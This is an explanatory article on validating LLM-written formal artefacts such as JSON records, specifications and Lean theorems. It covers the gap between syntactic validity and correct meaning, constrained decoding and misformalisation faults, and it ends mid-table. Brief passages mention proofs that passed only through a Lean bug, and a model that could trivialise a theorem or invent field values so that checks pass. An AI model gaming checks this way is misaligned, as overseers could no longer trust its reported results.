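# Automated checks and human validation of formal artefacts written by AI models

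## What it means for a formal artefact to be correct

A formal artefact is an output in a language with exact rules. Examples include programs, specifications of what a program should do, SQL database queries, records in JSON (a text format of labelled fields that much web software uses to exchange data), and theorem statements in Lean (a language whose checker can confirm mathematical proofs). Large language models (LLMs) now write all of these from requests in ordinary language. Because the rules are exact, a second program can check the result automatically.

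That second program checks the artefact's form, but models more often fail to make the artefact mean what somebody asked for. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 34 studies published between 2022 and April 2026 and concluded that LLMs generally do well on syntax and struggle with meaning, which is one reason so many of the systems in the review keep a person in the loop. Models sometimes fail on syntax too; in one of the studies, none of GPT-4's formal models compiled at the first attempt. GPT-4 and many of the other models in the review are old, so the review is better evidence for the kind of difficulty models have than for its present size.

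### One order, three records

Suppose a customer sends a company an order that reads "due 03/04/2026", and the company uses an LLM to turn orders into JSON records with a field for the due date. Here are three records the model might write:

- `{"due": "4 March"}`
- `{"due": "2026-03-04"}`
- `{"due": "2026-04-03"}`

The company requires dates in the form year-month-day. The first record breaks this rule. The other two follow it but give dates a month apart: 4 March, which is right if the sender writes the month first, as Americans do, and 3 April, which is right if the sender writes the day first, as the British do. ISO, the international standards body, uses a similar example (01/05/22, which could be January 5 or May 1) to argue for writing dates as YYYY-MM-DD. That format removes the ambiguity from the record but not from the order, so a model that misreads the order will record the wrong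 day in the correct format.

A *validator* is a program that accepts or rejects an artefact by fixed rules. For JSON, the rules are usually written as a schema, a document that lists which fields a record must have and what those fields may contain. An artefact has *syntactic validity* if it obeys the rules of its language or schema, which may mean that it parses, matches the schema, type-checks or compiles. The second and third records are syntactically valid. Whether "4 March" fails depends on a setting. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft of the standard, requires validators to leave the checking of formats such as "date" switched off by default, so "4 March" passes as a string under the default settings. The draft also limits what a format check must do when it is on. For example, a validator isn't expected to send an email to find out whether an address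 exists.

An artefact is *semantically correct* if it means what the request meant. For translations into a formal language, people also call this faithfulness. If the sender of the order is in Chicago and follows the American date convention, "2026-03-04" is semantically correct and "2026-04-03" is wrong.

There are two common ways to check an artefact against what the sender meant. One is to have a program compare the model's output with a *reference answer*, also called the gold answer, which is an artefact that people have written or approved. A clerk who knows the Chicago customer might store "2026-03-04" as the reference answer for this order. The other is *human validation*, in which a person who knows the language and the subject judges whether the artefact matches the request. Here the clerk would compare the record with the order, look up the customer's address and, if the date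 was still unclear, telephone the customer.

### Why a validator cannot supply the meaning

A validator receives the artefact and the rules but not the intent, so it cannot compare the artefact with the intent. Let *V(a, R)* be the validator's verdict on artefact *a* under rules *R*, and let *C(a, i)* be whether *a* is correct given intent *i*. Suppose *a* is the record with "2026-03-04", *R* is fixed, and the sender in Chicago is replaced by one in London who typed the same characters. *C* changes from true to false, but *V* cannot change because neither of its inputs has changed. Any verdict is therefore wrong for one of the two senders, and no choice of *R* can fix this as long as the same rules have to serve both.

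The JSON Schema draft requires this. As Dusseault and colleagues define it, validation must depend only on the schema and the input. A scheme that consults outside data is possible, but it is not validation in this sense. So if the order arrived on 20 March 2026, any clerk would see that 4 March cannot be the due date, but a conforming validator must not consult the calendar.

A stricter schema that permitted only "2026-03-04" would reject the April date. But somebody would have to work out what the sender meant before writing that schema, so it would in effect be a reference answer.

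The argument also applies to any other checker, including a human, that receives only the order and the record, because its inputs are the same whether the sender is in Chicago or London. Reading the order helps a checker catch many mistakes (a record that said 2027, for instance), but the checker can't resolve the ambiguity without further information, such as an address, earlier orders or a reply from the customer.

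A program can run without error and still not do what the user meant. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a function to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the function might return [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], dropping every number that repeats. Both are reasonable readings of the request. Lahiri calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap", and holds that only the user can decide whether a specification is correct. One remedy is to ask the user when the readings differ. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and shows the user a concrete input and output to approve or reject. In a study with 15 professional developers, the rate at which they correctly judged AI-written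 code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder, though the study was small and used benchmark problems.

### The checks in order of what they take in

The usual checks differ mainly in how much information each receives. The table puts them in order, from the least to the most.

| Check | What it examines | Result for the order |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | The text, against the grammar of the language | Accepts all three records; would reject a missing bracket |
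| Schema validator | The parsed record, against the schema | Rejects "4 March" if date checking is on; accepts both dates |
| Type checker | The kinds of value that each part of a program or statement combines | Rejects code that adds a date to a price; accepts either date |
| Execution or model checking | What the artefact does when run, or every state it can reach | A delivery program runs without error on either date |
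| Comparison with a reference answer | The artefact and an answer that people approved | Accepts the date the clerk stored; rejects the other |
| LLM judge | The wording of the request beside the artefact | May flag the ambiguity, or guess |
| Human reader | Request, artefact, knowledge of the subject and, if available, the sender | Can find out which day the sender meant |

An LLM judge is a language model asked to grade whether an artefact matches the request. Model checking searches all the states a described system can reach, looking for one that breaks a stated property.

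Researchers tend to run the checks in roughly this order, since the early ones take little compute and the later ones often need an artefact that already parses. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 open-weight models on specifications in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems. Only specifications that parsed went on to a model checker. With the best of four prompting strategies, 162 of 650 attempts parsed and 56 passed the model checker. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) also check syntax first, allowing a model up to five attempts at correcting a formula's syntax before comparing its meaning. The LLM judge often comes late and has a small role. In *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026), a judge rules on an individual test only when automated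 tools cannot decide whether the specification passes it.

The table orders checks by information, and a check further down is not always more accurate. Experts in formal languages can miss errors that automated tests find. In Lahiri's example, GPT-4 wrote a specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, for a function that returns the common elements of two arrays. The specification required that every element of the result occur in both inputs and that the result contain no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but automated tests showed that it was incomplete. It did not require the common elements to appear in the result, so a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Lahiri reports that, across the whole evaluation, automated measures found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that the human labelling had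 missed.

### False acceptance, false rejection and the gap

A *false acceptance* occurs when a check passes an artefact that is semantically wrong. This happens when the schema validator passes "2026-04-03" for the customer in Chicago, and it happened when the expert reviewers passed the Dafny specification. A *false rejection* occurs when a check rejects an artefact that is semantically correct. For example, the validator would reject a record reading "4 March 2026" for breaking the format rule, even though it gives the right day for that customer.

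False rejections can also come from the test setup. In the TLA+ study, no specification passed the model checker under the other three prompting strategies, which the paper attributes to missing modules and to conflicts over the directory where the checker stores its states. A missing module may well be the AI model's error, but a directory conflict would make even a correct specification fail.

A specification is a check on programs, so it too can produce false rejections and false acceptances. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it does not reject valid implementations, and complete if it rejects incorrect ones.

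To measure how far form runs ahead of meaning in a model's output, one can subtract one share from another:

gap = P(valid) − P(valid and correct)

If 90 of 100 outputs are valid and 60 are both valid and semantically correct, the gap between the two rates is 30 percentage points. The 30 outputs that make up this gap are valid but semantically incorrect, so they are the form check's false acceptances.

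The gap is a share of all outputs, so it understates the error rate for a user who receives only the valid ones. That user will find 30 of every 90 wrong, which is a third. A second model with 40 valid outputs and 10 correct ones would have the same gap of 30 points, but three quarters of its valid outputs would be wrong. The gap can also widen without any output getting worse. If a repair program fixed the form of the 10 invalid outputs but left them all with the wrong meaning, there would be 100 valid outputs and still 60 correct ones, for a gap of 40 points. If 4 of the 10 invalid outputs had the right meaning, the gap would still be 30 points, because the formula leaves out false rejections. Finally, errors in whatever check is used to count the 60 correct outputs affect the result, although one can correct for them if their frequency is known.

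The gap between syntactic validity and correct meaning can be much larger than 30 points. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark of planning problems on which syntactic validity reached 96.1%, but GPT-4o, given no examples, got the meaning right in only 24.8% of cases and the best specially trained model in 34.2%. Both of these figures are for older models.

### Verification and validation

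Software engineers distinguished verification from validation long before language models existed. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, a textbook extract, credits Barry Boehm with expressing the distinction as two questions in 1984, "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. NASA's software engineering handbook describes verification as confirming that work products reflect the requirements specified for them. SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*, from an online handbook of systems engineering, similarly describes it as checking whether a system satisfies the requirements that people specified and agreed. Its companion entry, SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)*, covers the intended use and the needs of customers and users. The two questions are clear enough, although the official definitions overlap somewhat.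 One IEEE definition of validation includes meeting the system requirements as well as solving the right problem.

In the engineers' sense of the terms, a JSON validator performs verification, because it compares a record with written rules, while human validation is validation. A report that a model's output "was validated" could therefore refer to either process.

Verification always needs something to verify against. Dijkstra (1988), in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, wrote that a program by itself is "no more than half a conjecture", the other half being the specification it should satisfy. A proof can establish the whole conjecture, and it is the most thorough form of verification. In Lahiri's comparison, tests cover finitely many inputs, run-time checks cover the executions that actually happen, and a proof covers every possible input. But a proof does not show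 that the specification is what anybody wanted. For example, one could prove that a delivery program always ships on the day in the record, but the goods for the customer in Chicago would still leave on 3 April, even if the customer wanted a different day.

When a model writes the specification too, the second half of the conjecture needs its own validation. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes a task to return the longest string in a list. The model's specification included a condition evidently intended to pick the first string in case of a tie. It required that the position of the result not come after the position of any string of the same length. But the condition applied to *every* position at which the result occurs. In the list ["a", "a"], the result "a" occurs at positions 0 and 1, so the condition requires 1 ≤ 0, which is false. No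 program can satisfy the specification on that input. The specification compiled even though it would reject every correct program.

That error can be detected because it makes verification fail, but other errors let verification succeed. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) therefore adds manual inspection to automatic verification, and sorts specifications into correct, wrong, weak and misled. A weak specification demands too little, like the one that an empty list satisfies. A misled specification follows the program instead of the requirement, so it can contain the same mistake as the program, and the two will still agree.

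## Schema validators: correct form, wrong values

Suppose the customer in Chicago sends a longer order, this time with a clear date: "Please send 12 desk lamps and 3 chairs to our Chicago office by standard delivery, to arrive by March 4, 2026. Bill our Boston office." The company checks its records against this JSON Schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["ship_to", "bill_to", "phone", "speed", "due", "items"],
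  "additionalProperties": false,
  "properties": {
    "ship_to": {"type": "string"},
    "bill_to": {"type": "string"},
    "phone": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
    "speed": {"enum": ["standard", "express"]},
    "due": {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
    "items": {
      "type": "array",
      "minItems": 1,
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "required": ["product", "quantity"],
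        "properties": {
          "product": {"type": "string"},
          "quantity": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 500}
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

A correct record looks like this:

```json
{"ship_to": "Chicago", "bill_to": "Boston", "phone": null,
 "speed": "standard", "due": "2026-03-04",
 "items": [{"product": "desk lamp", "quantity": 12},
           {"product": "chair", "quantity": 3}]}
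```

The validator first parses the text and stops if a bracket is missing. It then works through the record from the outermost object inwards, applying the schema's rules for each part. At the top level, it checks that the record is an object with all six required fields and no others. It then checks the value of each field, including every item in the list of items. If the record breaks any rule, the whole record is invalid.

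Each rule checks only one thing. A field listed under `properties` is optional unless it is also listed under `required`. The `minimum` rule applies only to numbers, so without the `type` rule, the string "twelve" would pass as a quantity.

Here is what the validator does with nine faulty versions of the record:

| Error | Result |
|---|---|
| `"quantity": "twelve"` | `type` rejects it |
| No `due` field | `required` rejects it |
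| `"speed": "urgent"` | `enum` rejects it |
| `"due": "March 4"` | `format` rejects it, if format checking is on |
| `"quantity": 1200` | `maximum` rejects it |
| `"quantity": 21` for the lamps | Passes |
| `"phone": "312-555-0142"`, a number the model made up | Passes |
| The chairs are missing from the list | Passes |
| `ship_to` is Boston and `bill_to` is Chicago | Passes |

With the last four records, the company would ship the wrong goods, ship to the wrong city or put a stranger's phone number on the parcel. A schema can make such errors more likely. If the company had not allowed `null` for the phone number, the truthful record would be invalid, and a model could pass the check only by inventing a value.

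### Enforcing the schema while the model writes

A validator checks a record after the model has written it. *Constrained decoding* applies the schema while the model writes, so the model cannot produce an invalid record.

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Before the model starts, the decoding software compiles the schema into a grammar. At each step the software works out the set *A(x)* of tokens that could follow the text so far, *x*, in a valid record. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

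p′(t | x) = p(t | x) / Σ p(u | x), where *t* is in *A(x)* and the sum runs over all *u* in *A(x)*

Suppose the model has written `"speed": "` and gives a 70% probability to "urgent", 20% to "express" and 10% to "standard" (treating each word as one token). The software removes "urgent", which leaves "express" with 67% and "standard" with 33%. The record will be valid, but it will probably contain "express", which is wrong. Without the constraint, the model would probably have written "urgent", the validator would have rejected the record, and somebody could have looked at it. The constraint makes no difference for the number of lamps, since 12 and 21 are both allowed.

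### How often valid records hold wrong values

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured form and values separately for 21 models. They gave each model a passage, a question and a schema, and compared its JSON with a reference answer written by people with some help from an LLM. The passages came from 5,000 sets of Wikipedia paragraphs, 209 PDF pages and 115 recorded meetings. The models received the PDFs and meetings as text transcripts, so the benchmark did not test how well they process images or audio.

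The main measure, *value accuracy*, is the share of individual values in the reference answer that the model's record matches exactly. A record that breaks the schema scores zero. These are the best results for each source:

| Source | Best model | Value accuracy | Valid records from that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GLM-4.7 | 83.0% | 97.2% |
| Images | Gemma-4-31B | 67.2% | 99.5% |
| Audio | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 23.7% | 86.0% |

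Valid JSON often contained wrong values. On audio, two models wrote valid JSON 99.1% of the time but got only 19.7% and 15.2% of the values right. On text, 99.97% of GPT-5.4's records were valid, but only 48.6% matched the reference answer completely.

Some of that gap comes from the scoring. Exact matching rejects "First of December" when the reference is "December 1st", and rejects a list with the right items in a different order. This especially lowers scores on the meetings, where a question might ask for the key technical decisions, which can be worded in many ways. When Singh and colleagues gave partial credit for shared words, Gemini-2.5-Flash's audio score rose from 23.7% to 46.4%. But models also made real errors. In one meeting the speakers discussed customers aged 15 to 35, and a model recorded "25 to 35".

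Human review can assess values more sensibly than exact matching. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues, 2026) collected 93,695 real requests to extract data from web pages, and 96.5% of the responses matched their schemas. Three of the authors then checked every value in 100 records drafted by GPT-5-nano, a small model, against the web pages. All 100 drafts complied with their schemas, because the team had discarded those that did not. The annotators still edited 77 of the records, changing 272 of 858 values (31.7%), adding 23 and removing 44.

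The 31.7% is only a rough guide to the error rate. Some of the values the annotators changed were right in substance, because their rules told them to replace paraphrases with the page's own wording. They also worked from the model's drafts, which may have led them to leave doubtful values alone. The team did not measure how often independent annotators would agree. I would still expect a good part of the 272 to be real errors, but the published figures don't show how many.

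A stronger model does not clearly produce more accurate values. On the same 100 pages, GPT-5.6 always complied with the schema and nearly always filled in the right fields, but its values scored 0.595 for similarity to the corrected records, compared with 0.640 for GPT-5-nano. The comparison is biased towards GPT-5-nano because the corrected records started from its drafts.

On simple documents the gap can be small. In *VAREX*, Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues (2026) filled in 1,777 US government forms with made-up values, and Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted 98.0% of the values exactly from images of the forms. Each value on a printed form is next to its label, so there is little to interpret. But small error rates add up over a record. The forms had a median of 11 fields, and if errors were independent, 98% accuracy per field would make 0.98¹¹ ≈ 80% of such records entirely correct. The measured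 share was 82.8%. With 369 fields and the same assumption of independence, even 99% accuracy per field would leave only about 2.5% of records free of errors.

Business tasks vary just as much. In *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) reported 5,400 runs of an older model, GPT-4o-mini, on five tasks through six Python set-ups. Automatic scorers flagged 642 of the 1,194 valid records that the model extracted from invoices and complaints, but only 9 of 737 valid report summaries. A single mismatched field could trigger a flag. Shapiro and colleagues warn that the flags are only candidate errors until people have reviewed them, which nobody had yet done.

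Their validity figures also need caution, because direct calls through the provider's software kit gave valid output 38.8% of the time in the main run but 100% of the time in a smaller follow-up. The lower figure seems more likely to come from a fault in the set-up than from a limit of the model.

### How enforcement can backfire

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) found that constrained decoding, which should make every record valid, lowered the share of valid records. The paper tested six leading models of the time on extracting records from 35 PDFs, using schemas of 12 to 369 fields. With the schema in the prompt, 107 of 210 records (51%) were valid. With the providers' structured output modes, which rely on constrained decoding, only 77 (37%) were.

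The clearest cause is that providers support only part of JSON Schema and reject schemas that are too complex. Without structured mode, the models produced valid records in 26 of 42 attempts at a résumé schema. In structured mode, every provider rejected that schema, so the count fell to zero. Ferguson and colleagues also suggest that enforcement is too rigid. A model running out of space can skip a section when it writes freely, but a grammar forces it to fill in every required field.

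Schema enforcement raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. GPT-5's share of correct fields on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%, while GPT-5.2's share on research papers rose from 6.2% to 51.0%.

Schema rejection remained a problem in later tests. When Brach and colleagues tried Claude Sonnet 4.6's structured mode, the provider rejected 4.5% of requests with the simplest schemas and 91% of those with the most complex, excluding rate-limited requests. When it accepted a schema, 99.9% of the records were valid.

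A rejected schema is easier to notice than a record that passes the schema with wrong values. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, studied such records using small models of up to 3 billion parameters. In the main experiment, enforcing the schema raised validity from 61.5% to 100%, but also raised the share of valid but wrong records from 49.5% to 88.9%. Much of that rise came from records that would otherwise have been invalid. The share that was both valid and correct hardly changed, going from 12.0% to 11.0%. But the models' answers also got worse. Ignoring format, they were right 19.7% of the time without enforcement and 11.0% with it.

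A calendar task isolates the loss of accuracy better, because every record was valid with or without enforcement. One model turned 200 requests into calendar entries and got 91.5% right when the prompt asked for JSON, but 48.0% when the software enforced the schema. In one case, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes. Of the 104 wrong entries under enforcement, 102 were wrong only in the duration, so the size of the drop may be specific to this model and this field. Another small model, SmolLM2, became more accurate under enforcement in the main experiment, because it wrote such poor JSON without it.

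Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, found a similar trade on 995 emails with 22 mostly small and mid-sized open models. All the models had the schema and an example in the prompt, and the only difference was whether the software also enforced the schema:

| Outcome | Prompt only | Prompt and enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct records | 7,791 | 7,646 |
| Outright failures | 1,597 | 18 |
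| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |

Enforcement almost eliminated failures but did not produce more correct records. Many of the extra wrong values probably come from the 1,579 records that no longer failed, each of which could contain several. Enforcement also introduced errors into some records that had been correct. GPT-4o, which the team tested for comparison, made errors in 473 of the 995 records without enforcement and 555 with it.

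The evidence that enforcing a schema makes values less accurate is weaker for large models. Singh and colleagues tested enforcement on the meeting transcripts with three large models, and value accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. For small models, Ray recommends letting the model solve the task freely and then putting the answer into the schema. In a small trial with four models, this method produced correct records 40.7% of the time, compared with 26.8% when the models wrote straight into the schema.

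### What richer rules add

One way to catch more errors is to declare more rules. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, studied this with argument graphs, which list the statements in a text and show which ones support or attack others. From 112 human-annotated graphs, they made 404 defective ones by introducing one defect at a time: a missing field, a duplicate identifier, a reference to a statement that does not exist, or a loop of statements that support one another. A schema cannot forbid loops, so their validator combined a schema with code that follows the links through the graph.

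The validator caught all 404 defects, which was guaranteed because the experiment used only kinds of defect that it checks for. For each kind of defect, an LLM reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, flagged at least 93% of the graphs in all three of its runs. However, it also wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs (9.8%), and its verdict changed between identical calls on 6.2% of the correct graphs. The validator never rejected a correct graph, always gave the same verdict and took about a millisecond, compared with nearly three seconds for the reviewer.

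But the validator could only apply rules that somebody had written. In a further test, the same model filled in extra fields for each graph. Three of these fields had a fixed list of permitted values, and the model used only those values. The argument type was a free-text field with an informal instruction to use a standard catalogue, and 24 of the 112 graphs contained a type that was not in it. The validator had no list to compare the types with, and the reviewer had no criterion to apply, so neither could detect the problem. Bąba and Chudziak attribute this to the schema, which had never declared the permitted values, rather than to the difficulty of the check. Adding the catalogue to the schema would fix the problem, although the validator would still accept a wrong type if it came from the catalogue.

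Rules that connect several fields can go further. JSON Schema can express some of these, such as "if the speed is express, there must be a phone number". It cannot do arithmetic, so a rule that the prices must add up to the total needs ordinary code. With such code and some extra information, the company could catch all four of the errors that passed its schema:

- **The wrong quantity and the missing chairs.** If the order states a total price, the code can multiply quantities by prices and compare the result with it.
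- **The invented phone number.** The code can search the order for the number and reject the record if it isn't there.
- **The swapped cities.** The code can compare the addresses with the customer's file.

Each of these checks can fail. The price check works only if the model copied the total from the order; if it calculated the total from its own wrong quantities, the numbers will still add up. Searching the order for each value would not catch the swapped cities, because both names occur in it, and it would wrongly reject "2026-03-04", because the customer wrote "March 4, 2026". The customer's file may be out of date. A tighter range, such as a limit of 120 minutes, would have stopped the 180-minute meeting in the calendar task, but it would also block a genuine three-hour meeting and let through 90 minutes in place of 30.

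There is little evidence so far on how much such rules help in practice. When Shapiro and colleagues added task-specific validators to one of their set-ups, average quality rose from 0.966 to 0.973 on questions about company policy and from 0.920 to 0.933 on routing support requests, but did not change on database queries. Each task had only 15 cases, and the scores were already high.

Richer schemas also run into the providers' limits on complexity, so it makes sense to keep the enforced schema simple and check the other rules in code afterwards. If the order gives no prices, though, those rules can't detect that the model wrote 21 lamps when the customer wanted 12. A person or an LLM judge has to check the output against the order itself.

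## Type checkers and proof checkers: valid theorems that say something else

A schema validator mostly checks the values in a record one at a time, while a type checker checks how the parts of an expression fit together. Lean's type checker does this for mathematics, and its proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms. Both are much harder to pass than a schema validator, but they don't take the user's request as input either, so a theorem can pass both and still not be the one the user asked for.

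### What Lean certifies

Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 2 has the type ℕ, the natural numbers, and a claim such as 2 + 2 = 4 has the type `Prop`, short for proposition. When somebody submits a statement, Lean looks up every name in the imported libraries, fills in whatever the author left implicit (such as which kind of addition the plus sign stands for), and checks that every function receives arguments of the right type. A statement that passes is *well typed*. Lean rejects `2 + 2 = "four"` because the two sides of an equation must have the same type. It accepts `2 + 2 = 5`, which is false but makes sense as a claim.

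In Lean, a proof is also an expression, and its type is the statement it proves. To check a proof, a component called the *kernel* works out the proof's type by fixed rules and compares it with the statement. If they match, the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports.

In Lean, an author can state a theorem without proving it by writing `sorry` in place of the proof. The file still compiles, with a warning. Researchers who test how well models translate mathematics into Lean often ask for statements in this form. Compiling then shows only that the statement is well typed.

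*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, explains that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that it is the intended statement. It describes a series of increasingly strict checks. One command lists the axioms behind a proof, which exposes a hidden `sorry` or an axiom added to make the proof easier. The strictest check uses a program called comparator. A person writes the statements in a trusted file, the model submits proofs, and comparator confirms that they prove exactly those statements, using the same definitions and no extra axioms. The manual lists human error in the trusted file among the remaining risks.

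Proof checking is very reliable, though it has had bugs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a file compile without errors although the kernel had never checked the theorem. At least three published proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. In August 2026, Lean's developers also dealt with bugs in the kernel. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's chief architect, reports that Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so users can check a proof with several independently written programs. Anthropic's model Claude wrote one of these kernels under close human supervision and proved it consistent. This work reduces the risk that Lean will accept an invalid proof, but a valid proof can still be of the wrong statement.

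### When the model writes the statement

If a mathematician writes the statement and a model supplies the proof, Lean's acceptance of the proof is close to conclusive, because the model can't make the task easier by changing the theorem. In *autoformalisation*, however, a model translates the statement from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, so the model's output determines what Lean checks. The model could write `1 = 1` in place of any textbook theorem, and the result would compile and have a valid proof.

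Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has done much to bring Lean to other mathematicians, gives a less obvious example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Here is a lightly rewritten form of his attempt to state it in Lean:

```lean
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
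  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ¬ (a^n + b^n = c^n)
```

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. The code compiles because every part has the right type. For example, the equation in brackets compares two natural numbers. But the statement is false, because ℕ includes 0 in Lean, and a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0. There are many other counterexamples, such as a = 0 and b = c = 1. Requiring a and b to be positive would fix the statement.

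Nobody could prove the faulty version, so anyone who tried would discover the mistake. Neither the compiler nor the statement's name reveals it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who think they have proved something, warns that a statement called `TheRiemannHypothesis` need not be the Riemann hypothesis. Users can also redefine the natural numbers or the operations on them, so that a statement looks exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem but means something else. For any theorem that Mathlib does not already state, the guide requires a Lean expert to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim.

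Even a correct Lean statement may be a different result from the one that readers care about. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard writes that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. (Research-level statements can also rest on thousands of lines of new definitions, a difficulty for the section on human validation.)

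### How a statement loses its meaning

A *misformalisation* is a valid formal statement that does not mean the same thing as the informal statement it is based on. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used collections of Lean problems and classified the faults they found. Both people and models wrote these statements, and the maintainers have since corrected some of them.

One common fault is a missing hypothesis. In a problem from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad, the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in a plane is coloured red, and competitors must prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. An early Lean version omitted the condition that the 997 points are different, which a human competitor would take for granted. Without it the statement is false, because if all the points are in the same place, there is only one red point.

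Omitting a hypothesis does not always make a theorem false. In another example from the audit, the Lean version of a linear algebra textbook exercise leaves out the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional. The theorem still holds without this condition, because every subspace of any vector space has a complement, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues believe that it fails. (The existence of complements depends on the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's standard axioms.) The Lean statement is more general than the exercise, and a reviewer would have to decide whether that counts as faithful.

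A translation can also drop part of a problem. The 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asked competitors to prove that a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0 for the sides a, b and c of any triangle, and to determine when equality holds. One Lean version contains only the inequality, so a model could get full credit for proving the inequality alone. A later version adds that equality holds exactly when a = b = c.

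Letting a variable range over the wrong domain can produce a *vacuous statement*, one that is true only because its assumptions can never hold together. One problem gives a sequence of numbers in which, for every positive integer n, the sum of a_d over all divisors d of n is 2ⁿ, and asks for a proof that n divides a_n. The Lean version lets n be any natural number, including 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 to be empty, so for n = 0 the hypothesis requires an empty sum, which is 0, to equal 2⁰, which is 1. No sequence can satisfy that, so the theorem would remain true with any other conclusion, even a false one.

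The number 0 also causes the clearest case of vacuous assumptions in the audit. An Olympiad problem concerns an infinite word with minimal period N, meaning that N is the smallest positive number of places by which one can shift the word without changing it. The Lean version included the assumption that no natural number smaller than N is a period. But shifting a word by 0 places never changes it, so 0 is always a period and the assumption can never hold. Restricting the assumption to positive numbers would have avoided this.

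The remaining faults come from Lean's own conventions. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type. In the natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 to be 0, because the usual answer is negative and so is not in ℕ. Similarly, Mathlib defines any number divided by zero to be 0. The equation 1/x = 0 has no solution in ordinary mathematics, but in Lean x = 0 solves it. With these conventions, people who write proofs don't have to show that a denominator is nonzero each time they write a fraction. The conventions are harmless as long as the statement rules out the special cases.

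Truncated subtraction reverses the meaning of one problem in the audit. The problem defines M as the set of numbers a² + 1 and N as the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers, and the correct answer is that M is contained in N. The Lean version does the arithmetic in ℕ, which changes the values in N:

| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
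| b² − 4b + 5 in Lean's ℕ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

M consists of 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. In ordinary arithmetic, N contains all of these numbers and 1. In Lean, N lacks both 1 and 2, so N is contained in M instead, and the Lean theorem is false.

*FormalRx* (2026) proposes another classification, which puts such cases under implementation errors, where a statement looks right on paper but Lean computes something different. This category includes mistakes about the order of operations. For example, Lean parses `∑ i ∈ s, f i + 1` as adding 1 once, after the sum, although the writer may have wanted to add it to every term. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of Lean problem statements in a Google DeepMind repository, attributes 103 of its recorded misformalisations (35.4%) to similar subtleties in how Lean represents types or operators.

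Changing the order of "for all" and "there exists" can also change a theorem's meaning. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) discusses the theorem that a continuous function f on a compact set K attains its maximum. For a nonempty K, this means that there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. If a model instead wrote that for every y there is an x with f(y) ≤ f(x), the statement would still compile, but it would be trivial, since one can always choose x = y.

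If a model misspells a variable name, the error can also go unnoticed. When the `autoImplicit` setting is on, Lean may treat an undeclared symbol as a new variable instead of reporting an error. The statement may then compile with an extra variable unrelated to the problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend switching the setting off.

Sometimes an accurate translation is false because the original problem is wrong. One problem in the audit gives x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x, as the formula for the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. Substituting for y turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, so the formula should have been u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. Translating the problem literally would produce a false theorem, but correcting it would depart from the text, so whoever judges the output needs a policy for these cases.

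### Which mistakes a proof exposes

Whether a proof attempt would reveal a misformalisation depends on whether the resulting statement is false or merely too easy:

| Problem | Fault in the Lean version | Resulting statement |
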